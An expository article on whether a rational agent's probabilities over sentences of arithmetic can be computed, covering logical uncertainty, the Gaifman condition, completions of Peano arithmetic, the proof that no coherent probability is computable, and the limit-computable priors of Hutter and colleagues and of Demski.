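# Computable Probability Models and Expressive Logical Beliefs for Rational Agents

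## Two ways to represent beliefs, and what it means to compute them

In philosophy, economics and computer science, a rational agent has beliefs about its situation and chooses its actions based on them. The standard theory, Bayesianism, represents those beliefs as probabilities, numbers from 0 to 1, which the agent revises by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. From 1956 on, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that any such system should meet two demands. According to *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026), the language of the agent's hypotheses should be rich enough for science, and therefore at least for arithmetic, and the probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable by a machine. No system meets both demands in full, and much of the literature on computable beliefs is about which one to relax and by how much.

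### A coin and a digit of pi

An agent that doesn't know whether a coin will land heads, or whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, might reasonably start with a probability of 1/2 for heads and 1/10 for the 7. To find out how the coin lands, the agent has to look. It can find the digit by calculation alone, because it already has the definition of π, which determines the answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the source of the digit example, calls uncertainty about the coin empirical and uncertainty about the digit logical. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from known facts, or about what a known computation will output.

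Standard probability theory allows an agent to be uncertain about the coin but not about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds in every possible case in which A holds. Let φ be the claim that the digit is a 7. If φ is true, it is true in every possible case, because it is a fact of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. The agent must therefore give φ at least the probability it gives "1 + 1 = 2", which is 1. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and φ gets probability 0. Either way, a probability of 1/10 breaks the law, even though it looks sensible. The argument does not apply to the coin, because "1 + 1 = 2" does not imply that the coin lands heads; there is a possible case in which it lands tails.

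This result comes from assuming logical omniscience, which means that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) regard this assumption as central to classical Bayesian rationality. They also describe an agent that the classical picture leaves out, which knows the true physics and initial conditions of its universe but can work out their consequences only very roughly.

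Mathematicians are in that position all the time. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper with the Riemann hypothesis, which then had a good deal of evidence behind it but no proof. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's AI models, proved it on November 20, 2026, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. A logically omniscient agent would have given the hypothesis probability 1 from the day Riemann stated it, and would have learned nothing from the proof.

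Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this difficulty to at least 1950, in the work of the statistician I. J. Good. In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed the natural fix of relaxing the inequality until someone has proved the implication. This lets the agent remain uncertain about the digit, but gives no guidance about how uncertain to be. Before the calculation, probabilities of 1/10 and 0.99 are equally acceptable. Yet an agent that was almost sure of some remote digit for no reason would seem to be reasoning badly, and a theory of logical uncertainty should explain why.

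### Programs or sentences

One way to represent an agent's beliefs is to encode everything it will ever observe as a string of 0s and 1s. A belief state μ then gives each finite string x a probability μ(x) that the observations begin with x. Since either a 0 or a 1 comes next, μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1). A hypothesis is a program that generates data, possibly with random steps. A program that simulates a fair coin gives every string of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ, while a program that prints 010101… gives probability 1 to 0101 and 0 to 0110. After observing x, the agent predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability μ(x1)/μ(x). The best-known predictor of this type is the Solomonoff mixture, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It averages over all programs that could generate the data, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

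The other way starts from a formal language, which is a set of symbols with strict rules for combining them into sentences. In the language of arithmetic, the variables range over the natural numbers. The symbols include 0, a successor symbol S ("the next number"), +, ×, < and the logical symbols: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then), ∀ (for every) and ∃ (there is). A probability on sentences is a function P that gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1.

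In such a language an agent can have a belief about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Write 1 for S0 and 2 for SS0, and let Prime(p) abbreviate

1 < p ∧ ∀a ∀b (a × b = p → (a = 1 ∨ b = 1)).

The conjecture is then

∀n (1 < n → ∃p ∃q (Prime(p) ∧ Prime(q) ∧ p + q = 2 × n)).

This is one sentence, and P gives it one number. In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir showed how to add empirical symbols to arithmetic, such as a predicate H(n) for "toss n lands heads". A single function P can then assign probabilities to statements about the coin, the digit and the conjecture.

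An agent that assigns probabilities only to strings of observations can't represent Goldbach's conjecture directly, because the conjecture doesn't report anything the agent sees. The agent can represent it indirectly by observing a machine that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, printing a 0 for each number that is the sum of two primes and a 1 for each that is not. The conjecture then becomes the claim that the machine will print 0s forever, and the agent can bet on that as it would bet on a coin that has so far always landed tails.

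But this works only while the agent treats the machine as a black box. Once it knows the machine's program, it has a hypothesis that fixes the entire stream. To do a Bayesian update, the agent must then know what that hypothesis predicts. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that does not know the consequences of a hypothesis cannot tell how much credit to give it when the data arrive. So the agent again has no doubt about Goldbach, because it is logically omniscient rather than because it has any insight into primes.

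### Machines, axioms and proofs

Asking whether an agent could compute its beliefs requires a definition of computing, and the usual one is Alan Turing's. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines each step. Turing argued that such machines can calculate anything that a mechanical, step-by-step procedure can. Tamburrini (1998) explains in *Turing machines* that, if Turing was right, a proof that no Turing machine computes some function establishes an absolute limit on what agents can compute.

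Showing that a function is computable establishes less than showing that it is not, because the definition ignores time and memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes that some functions are computable in Turing's sense even though computing them might take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

The standard example of an uncomputable task is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always do this. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts that D will stop and stopping if H predicts that it won't. H's prediction would be wrong, so no such program exists.

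Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. By these axioms, 0 is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, and addition and multiplication follow their usual step-by-step rules. PA also includes the principle of induction, by which a property holds for every number if it holds for 0 and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n.

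A theorem of PA is a sentence with a finite proof from the axioms. A machine can check a proof line by line, so a program that runs through all possible proofs, shortest first, will eventually list every theorem. But a sentence that has not appeared yet may still be a theorem with a longer proof. A probability on sentences is coherent if it gives every theorem probability 1 and, whenever PA proves that two sentences A and B exclude each other, gives "A or B" the sum of their probabilities.

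Some sentences are undecidable in PA, meaning that PA proves neither the sentence nor its negation. Kurt Gödel showed that such sentences exist if PA is consistent. One of them expresses the consistency of PA. PA does not prove this sentence if PA is consistent, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, and it does not prove the negation if its theorems are true of the natural numbers.

The digit of π is different because a long enough calculation is a proof one way or the other. Goldbach's conjecture is in between. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and checking that number refutes the conjecture in PA. The conjecture can therefore be undecidable only if it is true. It was still open in September 2026, when OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker form, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*. In the weaker form, the two numbers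 that add up to the even number don't have to be prime, but each must have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats.

### Four grades of access

A program may still give some information about an uncomputable probability. Logicians grade such quantities by how much information a program can give about them, and four grades matter below.

A quantity is computable if a program can approximate it to within any requested margin of error. For example, π is computable because a program can return a fraction guaranteed to be within a billionth of π, or any smaller margin requested.

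A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below, though the program need not show how close it is. For example, let h be 1 if a certain program halts and 0 if it does not. To approach h, output 0, start running the program, and switch to 1 if it halts. An observer who sees a 1 knows the value of h, but one who sees a 0 can't tell whether the program will halt later. The Solomonoff mixture is also lower semicomputable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to approach its value for a string x by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a running total when it finishes printing x. The total never decreases, but nobody can tell how much the unfinished programs will add.

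A quantity is limit computable if a program's successive outputs converge to it. The outputs may go up as well as down, and there is no bound on the error at any stage. For example, a program can compute in the limit whether exactly one of two other programs halts. It outputs 0 while both are running, changes to 1 when one stops, and changes back to 0 if the other stops too. The output changes at most twice, so it settles, but while the other program is still running, there is no general way to tell whether the 1 will last. Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer.

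They also show that the Solomonoff mixture drops to this grade when an agent uses it to predict. A prediction is a ratio of two probabilities. The approximations to the numerator and denominator both increase, so the ratio can rise or fall. The lower grade is the relevant one for an agent because it acts on its predictions.

The weakest grade is arithmetical definability. A quantity is arithmetically definable if some formula in the language of arithmetic specifies its value to any accuracy, whether or not any program's outputs converge to it. For example, a formula can define what it means for a program to halt on every input: for every input n, there is a number t such that the program run on n stops within t steps. But no single procedure produces outputs that converge to the right answer for every program. Roughly, this is because a finite run can show that a program halts on the first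 million inputs without showing whether it halts on the next one.

Some quantities lie beyond even this. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

### Correct beliefs and usable beliefs

One extreme belief state gives every sentence probability 1/2. It is trivial to compute, but it gives 1 + 1 = 2 the same probability as 1 + 1 = 3. The opposite extreme gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one 0. By Tarski's theorem, it is not arithmetically definable, let alone computable. Any useful belief state lies somewhere between these extremes, and it cannot be both computable and coherent. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a choice between a distribution that cannot be computed and one that is inconsistent.

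The proposals for getting around this differ in two ways. One is how correct the agent's beliefs about mathematics must be. A theory might require probability 1 for all arithmetical truths, or only for the theorems of PA, or only in the long run. It might also require sensible probabilities before a proof is found, such as 1/10 for the digit of π.

The other is whether an agent can use the beliefs, and there is no agreement on how computable they must be for that. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal model must be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate one that isn't. Even this minimum excludes AIXI, a famous idealized reward-maximizing agent based on the Solomonoff mixture. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not limit computable, although a version that only has to achieve nearly the best reward is.

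Mercier and colleagues think this requirement is far too weak. They argue that a limit computable probability with no error bound at any stage of the calculation is as useless to a finite being as one that arithmetic cannot define. They take computability as the gold standard. Even that may not be enough for an agent with a deadline. The 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is computable, but no computer that anyone could build would ever reach it by any known method.

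## Why no computable probability can respect all of arithmetic

Putnam's demand for a rich language goes back to a dispute about the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's logic of science. Carnap wanted fixed rules for calculating the probability that evidence gives each hypothesis, which he called its "degree of confirmation". His definition worked only for very simple languages, with names for objects, a few predicates such as "red", and no words for "all" or "some". Critics doubted that anyone could extend it to a language fit for science. Putnam (1956), in *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages*, addressed this criticism, which he thought was relevant to every attempt to analyse induction in Carnap's way.

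The demand for accessible probabilities reflects Putnam's view of inductive logic. Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam’s Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam described it in a 1963 radio address as a design for a "learning machine", a computer that extrapolates regularities from data. By then Putnam had turned against the project. He argued in *‘Degree of confirmation’ and inductive logic*, from the same year, that no definition of degree of confirmation can be adequate, partly because every computable one misses some computable pattern in the data. Gaifman, in *Probability and Statistics*, credits Putnam's paper with pointing to a trade-off in which an agent's prior (its probabilities before any evidence) has to be more complex the more hypotheses the prior leaves open. Gaifman thought that researchers had neglected this trade-off.

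Putnam's 1963 argument is about predicting data. Mercier and colleagues show that his two demands conflict even before any data arrive, because of arithmetic alone. They try several sets of axioms for probability. Weaker axioms allow probabilities that are closer to being computable, but none of the sets they study allows fully computable ones.

### Probabilities that match every arithmetical truth

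Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, interpret the language of arithmetic plus H(n) ("toss n lands heads") in terms of possible worlds. A world specifies which tosses land heads. All worlds share the same numbers and the same arithmetic, so toss 13 lands heads in some worlds and tails in others, but 13 is prime in all of them. Their axioms for a probability P on the sentences of this language come down to three:

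1. If φ is true in every world, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If φ and ψ are not true together in any world, then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).
3. P(∃x ψ(x)) is the limit of P(ψ(0) ∨ ψ(1) ∨ … ∨ ψ(n)) as n grows.

The third axiom is the Gaifman condition, which Gaifman introduced in 1964. It requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers 0 to n has it. For example, the probability that at least one of tosses 0 to n of a fair coin lands heads is 1 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. This tends to 1, so "some toss lands heads" must have probability 1.

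A purely arithmetical sentence, one with no empirical symbols, is true in every world or in none, so P gives it probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. An agent with these beliefs already knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, even though it can be uncertain about the coin.

No program can compute such a P, because P is not even definable in arithmetic. Once every sentence is assigned a number, formulas of arithmetic can express facts about sentences. If some formula defined P to any requested accuracy, one could write a formula True(x) for "x is the number of an arithmetical sentence whose probability, approximated to within 1/4, is above 1/2". Since P gives every arithmetical sentence probability 0 or 1, True(x) would hold for exactly the numbers of the true ones, but by Tarski's theorem no such formula exists.

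The proof of Tarski's theorem uses a version of the liar paradox. Given any candidate for True(x), a technique of Gödel's produces a sentence L that is true exactly when True(x) fails for L's own number. True(x) is therefore wrong about L, since it fails for L's number if L is true and holds for it if L is false.

### Computing only the empirical part

Gaifman and Snir mention in passing that their probabilities have this feature. To get around it, they count P as definable, or computable, if its values on elementary sentences are. An elementary sentence combines simple empirical reports with "and", "or" and "not", as in H(3) ∧ ¬H(7). The values of P on these sentences determine all its other values, because arithmetical parts of a sentence are simply true or false, and the Gaifman condition gives the value for each additional quantifier as a limit. By this standard, the usual model of a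 biased coin is computable if heads has a computable probability p, since a particular series of k heads and m tails has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ.

Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for having arithmetic in the language, because the agent can compute its beliefs only about elementary sentences, which contain nothing from arithmetic except names for numbers.

For a fair coin, the sentence "there is a counterexample n to Goldbach's conjecture such that toss n lands heads" has probability 0 if the conjecture is true and at least 1/2 if it is false. The coin model determines which, but an agent that knows everything about the coin still has to settle the conjecture to find out. Gaifman and Snir mainly use the definition to compare how complex different priors are, and it suits that purpose, but it does not give an agent beliefs about arithmetic that it can use.

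A compromise would be to include only some arithmetical sentences. Arithmetic can define truth for sentences with up to any fixed number of switches between "for every" and "there is", so a probability could be definable on those sentences. Mercier and colleagues reject this too, because it leaves almost nothing if the probability has to be computable. The only arithmetical sentences left would be those in which every quantifier has an upper limit, such as "every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes". A finite calculation can check any of these.

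### The Gaifman condition

The first axiom builds in every arithmetical truth. Replacing truth with provability in PA weakens the axiom to a requirement of coherence, but Mercier and colleagues show that this does not help as long as the Gaifman condition stays. Any coherent probability that satisfies the condition still gives every true arithmetical sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

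For example, let C(n) mean that n is the code number of a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. If PA is consistent, no number is the code of such a proof, and for each n, PA proves this by calculation. So every C(n) has probability 0, and so does "some number up to n satisfies C", however large n is. By the Gaifman condition, "some number satisfies C" also has probability 0. The agent is then certain that PA is consistent, which PA does not prove.

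The same reasoning extends to all of arithmetic. If every quantifier in a sentence has an upper limit, PA proves or refutes the sentence by calculation, so P gives it the correct value. Suppose that P is correct about each of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. If ∃x ψ(x) is true, then some ψ(k) is true and has probability 1, so ∃x ψ(x) also has probability 1 because ψ(k) implies it. If ∃x ψ(x) is false, every ψ(k) has probability 0, and the Gaifman condition gives ∃x ψ(x) probability 0, just as it did for C. A sentence that begins with "for every" is equivalent to the negation of one that begins with "there is", so P is correct about those too. Adding quantifiers one at a time eventually covers every sentence. By Tarski's theorem, P is again not definable.

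The published version of this theorem has two small slips, neither of which affects the result. It has a product in the additivity rule where there should be a sum. Its proof also starts from sentences of the form "there is an n with a given checkable property", and justifies this by the fact that PA proves all the true ones. But handling the false ones, such as "some n has C", already requires the Gaifman condition.

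In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) explain the effect of the Gaifman condition in terms of models, the structures in which a set of axioms is true. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers, but also of structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers" that no numeral names. In some of these structures, one of the extra numbers counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, which is why PA cannot prove its own consistency. The Gaifman condition gives probability 0 to every model in which some property expressible in the language holds of an unnamed object but of no named one. For pure arithmetic, the same sentences are true in all the remaining models as in the ordinary numbers, so every sentence gets probability 0 or 1. Priors designed for learning usually keep the condition, however, because Hutter and colleagues also prove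 that an agent needs it to become confident of every possible general law as confirming instances accumulate.

Deleting the Gaifman condition from Gaifman and Snir's list would not be enough, because they also assume that every world contains only the ordinary numbers, and for arithmetical sentences this fixed domain already implies the condition. If ∃x ψ(x) is true, some number k satisfies ψ, so "one of 0 to n satisfies ψ" is true and has probability 1 once n reaches k. If ∃x ψ(x) is false, all the finite versions are false and have probability 0. In both cases, the probabilities of the finite versions converge to the probability of ∃x ψ(x).

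For empirical sentences, the implication also requires P to be countably additive, which means that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. "Some toss lands heads" is true in a world exactly when toss 0 lands heads, or toss 1, or toss 2, and so on, and getting its probability as a limit depends on countable additivity. Mercier and colleagues state the implication without this assumption. They rely on a lemma they credit to Gaifman and Snir, who prove it only for probabilities that already satisfy the Gaifman condition.

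The implication can fail without countable additivity. Suppose a lottery has infinitely many tickets and exactly one wins, but each ticket has probability 0 of winning. This is consistent with the first two axioms, yet "some ticket wins" has probability 1 while "one of tickets 0 to n wins" has probability 0 for every n. This failure does not make definable probabilities possible, because the contradiction with Tarski's theorem comes from arithmetical sentences alone. A definable probability on the full language requires giving up both the Gaifman condition and the fixed domain.

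### Provability instead of truth

That leaves coherence by itself, and coherent probabilities can be limit computable. Mercier and colleagues' construction builds on a 1960 observation by the logician Solomon Feferman. It lists all the sentences of the language as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and starts with the theorems of PA. It then goes through the list in order and adds each sentence, unless PA together with the sentences added so far refutes it, in which case it adds the negation.

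The result is a completion of PA, a consistent set that contains all the theorems of PA and, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. Let P assign 1 to the sentences in the set and 0 to the others. P is coherent because the set contains every theorem and no two sentences that PA proves incompatible.

No program can carry out these steps exactly, since accepting a sentence requires knowing that no refutation exists. But a program can accept each sentence provisionally while it searches through all possible proofs. If it finds a refutation, it switches to the sentence's negation and reconsiders the later sentences. The first n sentences allow 2ⁿ combinations of answers, and the program works through these in a fixed order without going back, so it changes its answers for these sentences at most 2ⁿ − 1 times. The answers eventually stop changing, but in general nobody can tell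 whether the last change has happened.

This P is coherent, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose the list begins with "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it cannot refute this sentence, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. The construction therefore accepts the sentence and gives it probability 1. P then assigns probability 1 to "some number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1", but probability 0 to "n is the code of a proof of 0 = 1" for every particular n. The Gaifman condition rules out this combination.

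The simplest general statements of arithmetic say that every n has some property that a program can check. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that if a limit computable prior meets some plausible coherence requirements and ends up giving probability 1 to all true statements of this kind, it must end up disbelieving some true statements of the next kind. Those say that for every n there is an m with some checkable property, as in the claim that there is always a larger pair of twin primes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the result in *New report* (2014).

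An agent whose prior gives everything probability 0 or 1 also cannot learn. If P(E) = 1, conditioning on E changes nothing, and if P(E) = 0, the agent cannot condition on E at all. Mercier and colleagues fix this by constructing several completions, each starting from PA plus a different report about the data, and taking a weighted average of the resulting probabilities. Suppose one completion starts from "tosses 0 and 1 both land heads" and another from "both land tails", each with weight 1/2. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on toss 1 is 1/2. After toss 0 lands heads, only the first completion is left, and the probability rises to 1.

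A mixture of finitely many limit computable probabilities is also limit computable, and so are its conditional probabilities given evidence of positive probability. But the mixture can learn very little, because it can only choose among a fixed, finite set of complete theories. Mercier and colleagues offer it as a proof that coherent, definable priors capable of some learning exist. This leaves open whether limit computability makes such a prior usable in practice.

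### Why a coherent probability is never computable

The last of the four main theorems is that no coherent probability is computable. The proof shows how a program could turn a coherent probability into a completion of PA.

Suppose a program could compute a coherent P to any accuracy, and take the same list of sentences. Since P(φ₁) + P(¬φ₁) = 1, at least one of the two probabilities is positive. The program approximates both more and more closely until one approximation is larger than its margin of error. That probability must be positive, so the program chooses the corresponding answer. If both are positive, it chooses whichever it finds first.

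Now let A be the conjunction of all the answers chosen so far, with P(A) > 0, and let φ be the next sentence. By additivity,

P(A ∧ φ) + P(A ∧ ¬φ) = P(A) > 0,

so at least one of the two terms is positive, and the same search will find it. The program can continue like this forever, and it reaches every sentence after a finite time.

The program's answers are consistent with PA. If PA refuted the conjunction A of the answers at some stage, then ¬A would be a theorem with probability 1, and A would have probability 0. But the program keeps the probability of A above 0 at every stage. Any contradiction would involve only finitely many answers, so the complete list is consistent with PA too. The program would therefore compute a complete and consistent extension of PA.

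Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in the stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, shows that no program can do this. *Randomness below complete theories of arithmetic* (Barmpalias and Wang, 2022) similarly states that no computable procedure consistently evaluates the truth of every arithmetical sentence.

The reason is similar to the one for the halting problem. If a program could compute a completion, we could write a program D that looks up the completion's answer to the sentence "D prints 0". D prints 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. In both cases D finishes, and PA can prove what D printed by going through the calculation. PA therefore refutes the completion's answer, so the completion is not consistent with PA.

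Allowing larger errors does not help either. Suppose a program g outputs an estimate of P(φ) for every sentence φ. D can use g in place of the completion, printing 1 if g's estimate for "D prints 0" is above 1/2 and printing 0 otherwise. If D prints 1, the correct probability of "D prints 0" is 0, but g's estimate was above 1/2. If D prints 0, the correct probability is 1, but the estimate was at most 1/2. So every program that estimates a coherent probability is wrong by at least 1/2 about some sentence. Giving every sentence probability 1/2 guarantees an error no larger than that, and it requires no mathematics.

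The theorem also excludes lower semicomputable probabilities. If a program could approximate every value of P from below, it could also approximate P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ) from above, using its lower bounds on P(¬φ). The lower and upper bounds on P(φ) would converge, so the program could compute P(φ) to any accuracy, which the theorem shows is impossible.

Mercier and colleagues remark that the result is perhaps not surprising in retrospect. The impossibility comes from requiring both that every theorem have probability 1 and that probabilities be additive. No program can decide which sentences are theorems, but that alone does not rule out a computable function that gives every theorem probability 1. A function that gives probability 1 to every sentence does this, and it is trivial to compute. Additivity excludes that function, because φ and ¬φ cannot both have probability 1.

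Changing the axioms of arithmetic makes no difference, because the argument with D needs only a consistent theory that can prove the results of finished calculations. Theories far weaker than PA can do this, and so can stronger ones. Mercier and colleagues point out that science needs calculus and geometry as well as arithmetic, so a language that fully met Putnam's first demand would probably make the second even harder to meet.

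### Ways out

A probability on the whole language can be computable only if the agent is allowed not to know some theorems. Mercier and colleagues suggest exploring two ideas. One is to include "impossible worlds", which are sets of sentences that need not be consistent. The other is to require only that an agent be certain of B once it has learned A and "if A then B".

A computable probability can easily meet the second requirement. The agent can treat every sentence that is not itself a combination of other sentences as a separate fair coin toss, and work out the probabilities of combinations with a truth table. "A or not A" then gets probability 1, and the agent is certain of B after learning A and "if A then B". But 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 1 = 3 and Goldbach's conjecture all start at probability 1/2. The requirement makes the agent accept the conclusions of steps it has already taken, but does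 not guide its beliefs about sentences it has not yet proved or refuted. Mercier and colleagues see little point in using a logical language if the probabilities do not reflect how its sentences bear on each other, and those of the truth-table prior barely do.

The table lists what each workaround gives up. Two of the workarounds avoid the theorems by changing the task. Logical induction requires coherence only in the limit, and predictors such as the coin model in the first section don't use logical sentences.

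| Way out | What it gives up | How computable the probabilities can be |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the elementary empirical sentences (Gaifman and Snir) | Access to beliefs about arithmetic | Computable on elementary sentences, not definable on the whole language |
| Limit the quantifiers | Most of the language of arithmetic | Definable up to a fixed number of switches between quantifiers, computable only if every quantifier has an upper limit |
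| Replace truth with provability (Mercier and colleagues) | The Gaifman condition and the fixed domain | Limit computable |
| Require only truth-table logic | Probability 1 for every theorem | Computable |
| Require coherence only in the limit (logical induction) | Coherence at any finite stage | Computable at every stage |
| Assign probabilities only to strings of observations | Sentences about mathematics | Computable in many cases, such as a fair coin |

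## The case for a logical language even when its probabilities cannot be computed

Defenders of a rich logical language accept the theorems of the previous section. They propose to work out what ideal beliefs would be first, and to look for approximations afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, defend this order with an example from the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a position on the board does not determine the next move in the way that each step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies and works backwards from the final positions. No computer can search the whole tree, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that without the idea of it, confidence in any practical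 shortcut would be hard to justify.

The priors in this section are attempts to provide something similar for beliefs about mathematics and the world together.

### A prior that can confirm every general law

Hutter and colleagues work in higher-order logic, whose variables can stand for properties and functions as well as objects. They chose it because ordinary mathematical descriptions translate into it almost directly. Their wish-list for a probability on its sentences has six items:

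1. It agrees with what the agent already knows.
2. It allows a consistent procedure for drawing inferences.
3. It reduces to ordinary deduction when all the probabilities are 0 or 1.
4. It supports Bayesian reasoning from evidence.
5. It can learn in the limit.
6. It can confirm hypotheses that begin with "for every".

The last item requires both the Gaifman condition and a second condition, named after the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, that every sentence that might be true starts with a positive probability. The second condition is needed because Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of 0, however strong the evidence.

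"Might be true" must mean slightly more than "is consistent". Suppose a language has only one name, a, and consider the sentence "a is black, but something is not black". This sentence is consistent, but it can be true only if some object has no name. The Gaifman condition covers only named objects, so it gives the sentence probability 0. Hutter and colleagues therefore require a positive probability only for sentences that have a model in which, whenever something has a property, some named object has it.

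The existence proof constructs a suitable probability. Let χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, … be all the sentences that have such a model. For each χᵢ, one such model is chosen and given the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. Every χᵢ is true in its own chosen model, so its probability is at least that model's weight, which is positive.

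To see how this prior learns, number the ravens and let B(i) mean that raven i is black. If all ravens are black then the first n are, so Bayes' theorem gives

P(∀i B(i) | B(1) ∧ … ∧ B(n)) = P(∀i B(i)) / P(B(1) ∧ … ∧ B(n)).

Belief in the law after seeing n black ravens is the law's prior probability divided by the probability that the first n ravens are all black. The prior probability is positive by Cournot's condition. By the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls towards that prior probability as n grows, so the ratio tends to 1. For example, if the law's prior probability is 0.1 and the probability that the first n ravens are all black falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.11, belief in the law rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.91. Hutter and colleagues also prove the converse, that only a prior meeting both conditions can confirm every general law in this way.

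Hutter and colleagues contrast this with a prior that treats each raven as a separate toss of a fair coin. An agent with that prior gives the next raven a 1/2 chance of being black even after seeing a million black ones, and remains certain that a non-black raven exists. They conclude that the designer of a prior has to consider sentences with "for every" even if the agent only wants to predict the next raven. This overstates the case for logic, because a Solomonoff mixture also comes to expect black ravens. One of its programs prints "black" forever, and that program has substantial weight because it is short.

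Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that their construction depends on knowing which sentences have a suitable model, which no program can decide. They describe an agent that uses the prior to judge whether a regularity in its observations is real and then acts on the answer, but they call this agent fictitious because it could not carry out many of the steps. They say the main challenge for the future is to find reasonable approximations.

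That search can succeed only in part, for the reasons given in the previous section. Higher-order logic can express the axioms of arithmetic in a single sentence, and the prior gives that sentence a positive probability. Given that sentence, the Gaifman condition makes the agent certain of every arithmetical truth, so no program can approach the whole prior, even in the limit.

### Demski's random theories

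A prior without the Gaifman condition can do better on this point. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, first considers using the Solomonoff mixture directly, by numbering the sentences and letting bit n of a string record whether sentence n is true. But the mixture treats the bits as arbitrary data, so it leaves some probability on the negation of sentences that the agent has already accepted. Its programs also have to print their bits in order, while a search for proofs finds theorems in no convenient order. Demski's solution is to build logical consistency into the sampling:

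1. Draw a random sentence from a simple grammar that picks one symbol after another with fixed probabilities, so that long sentences are rare.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with all the sentences kept so far, and discard it otherwise.
3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that this process eventually keeps it. We can build in PA by starting with its axioms already on the list.

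A toy version has only four sentences, about an endless series of coin tosses. As before, H(n) means that toss n lands heads. Each sentence is half as likely to be drawn as the next shorter one: 8/15 for H(0), 4/15 for ¬H(0), 2/15 for ∀n H(n) and 1/15 for ¬∀n H(n). Suppose the first draw is H(0), which the process keeps. The second, ¬H(0), contradicts H(0), so the process discards it. The third, ∀n H(n), is consistent with H(0), so the process keeps it. From then on it discards ¬∀n H(n) every time, and the run ends with all tosses landing heads. The table covers all possible runs.

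| First sentence drawn | Chance | What the run keeps later |
|---|---|---|
| H(0) | 8/15 | ∀n H(n) with chance 2/3, ¬∀n H(n) with chance 1/3 |
| ¬H(0) | 4/15 | ¬∀n H(n) |
| ∀n H(n) | 2/15 | H(0) |
| ¬∀n H(n) | 1/15 | H(0) with chance 2/3, ¬H(0) with chance 1/3 |

Adding up the rows gives P(H(0)) = 32/45, or about 0.71, and P(∀n H(n)) = 22/45, or about 0.49. If the agent then sees toss 0 land heads, its probability for the general law rises to 22/32, or about 0.69.

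When the process draws from all the sentences of the language, the resulting probability is coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent list, so the process keeps it when it comes up, and every sentence eventually comes up. For any other sentence, the process eventually keeps either it or its negation, but never both. Each endless run therefore produces a completion. The construction in the previous section produced only one, because it took the sentences in a fixed order. Demski's process takes them in random order, so its probability is an average over many completions, with more weight on those that follow from short axioms.

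No program can carry out step 2 exactly, for the same reason as with the single completion. Demski approximates the probability of a sentence A with a program that does repeated runs. After each draw, the program searches for a contradiction for a limited time and drops the new sentence if it finds one. A run stops when A or ¬A is drawn and kept. The time limit increases from run to run. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so undetected contradictions become rarer, and the share of runs that end with A converges to P(A). But at any moment, some of the kept sentences may conflict in a way that only a much longer search would reveal. The prior is therefore limit computable, which is the best of the four grades that a coherent probability can reach.

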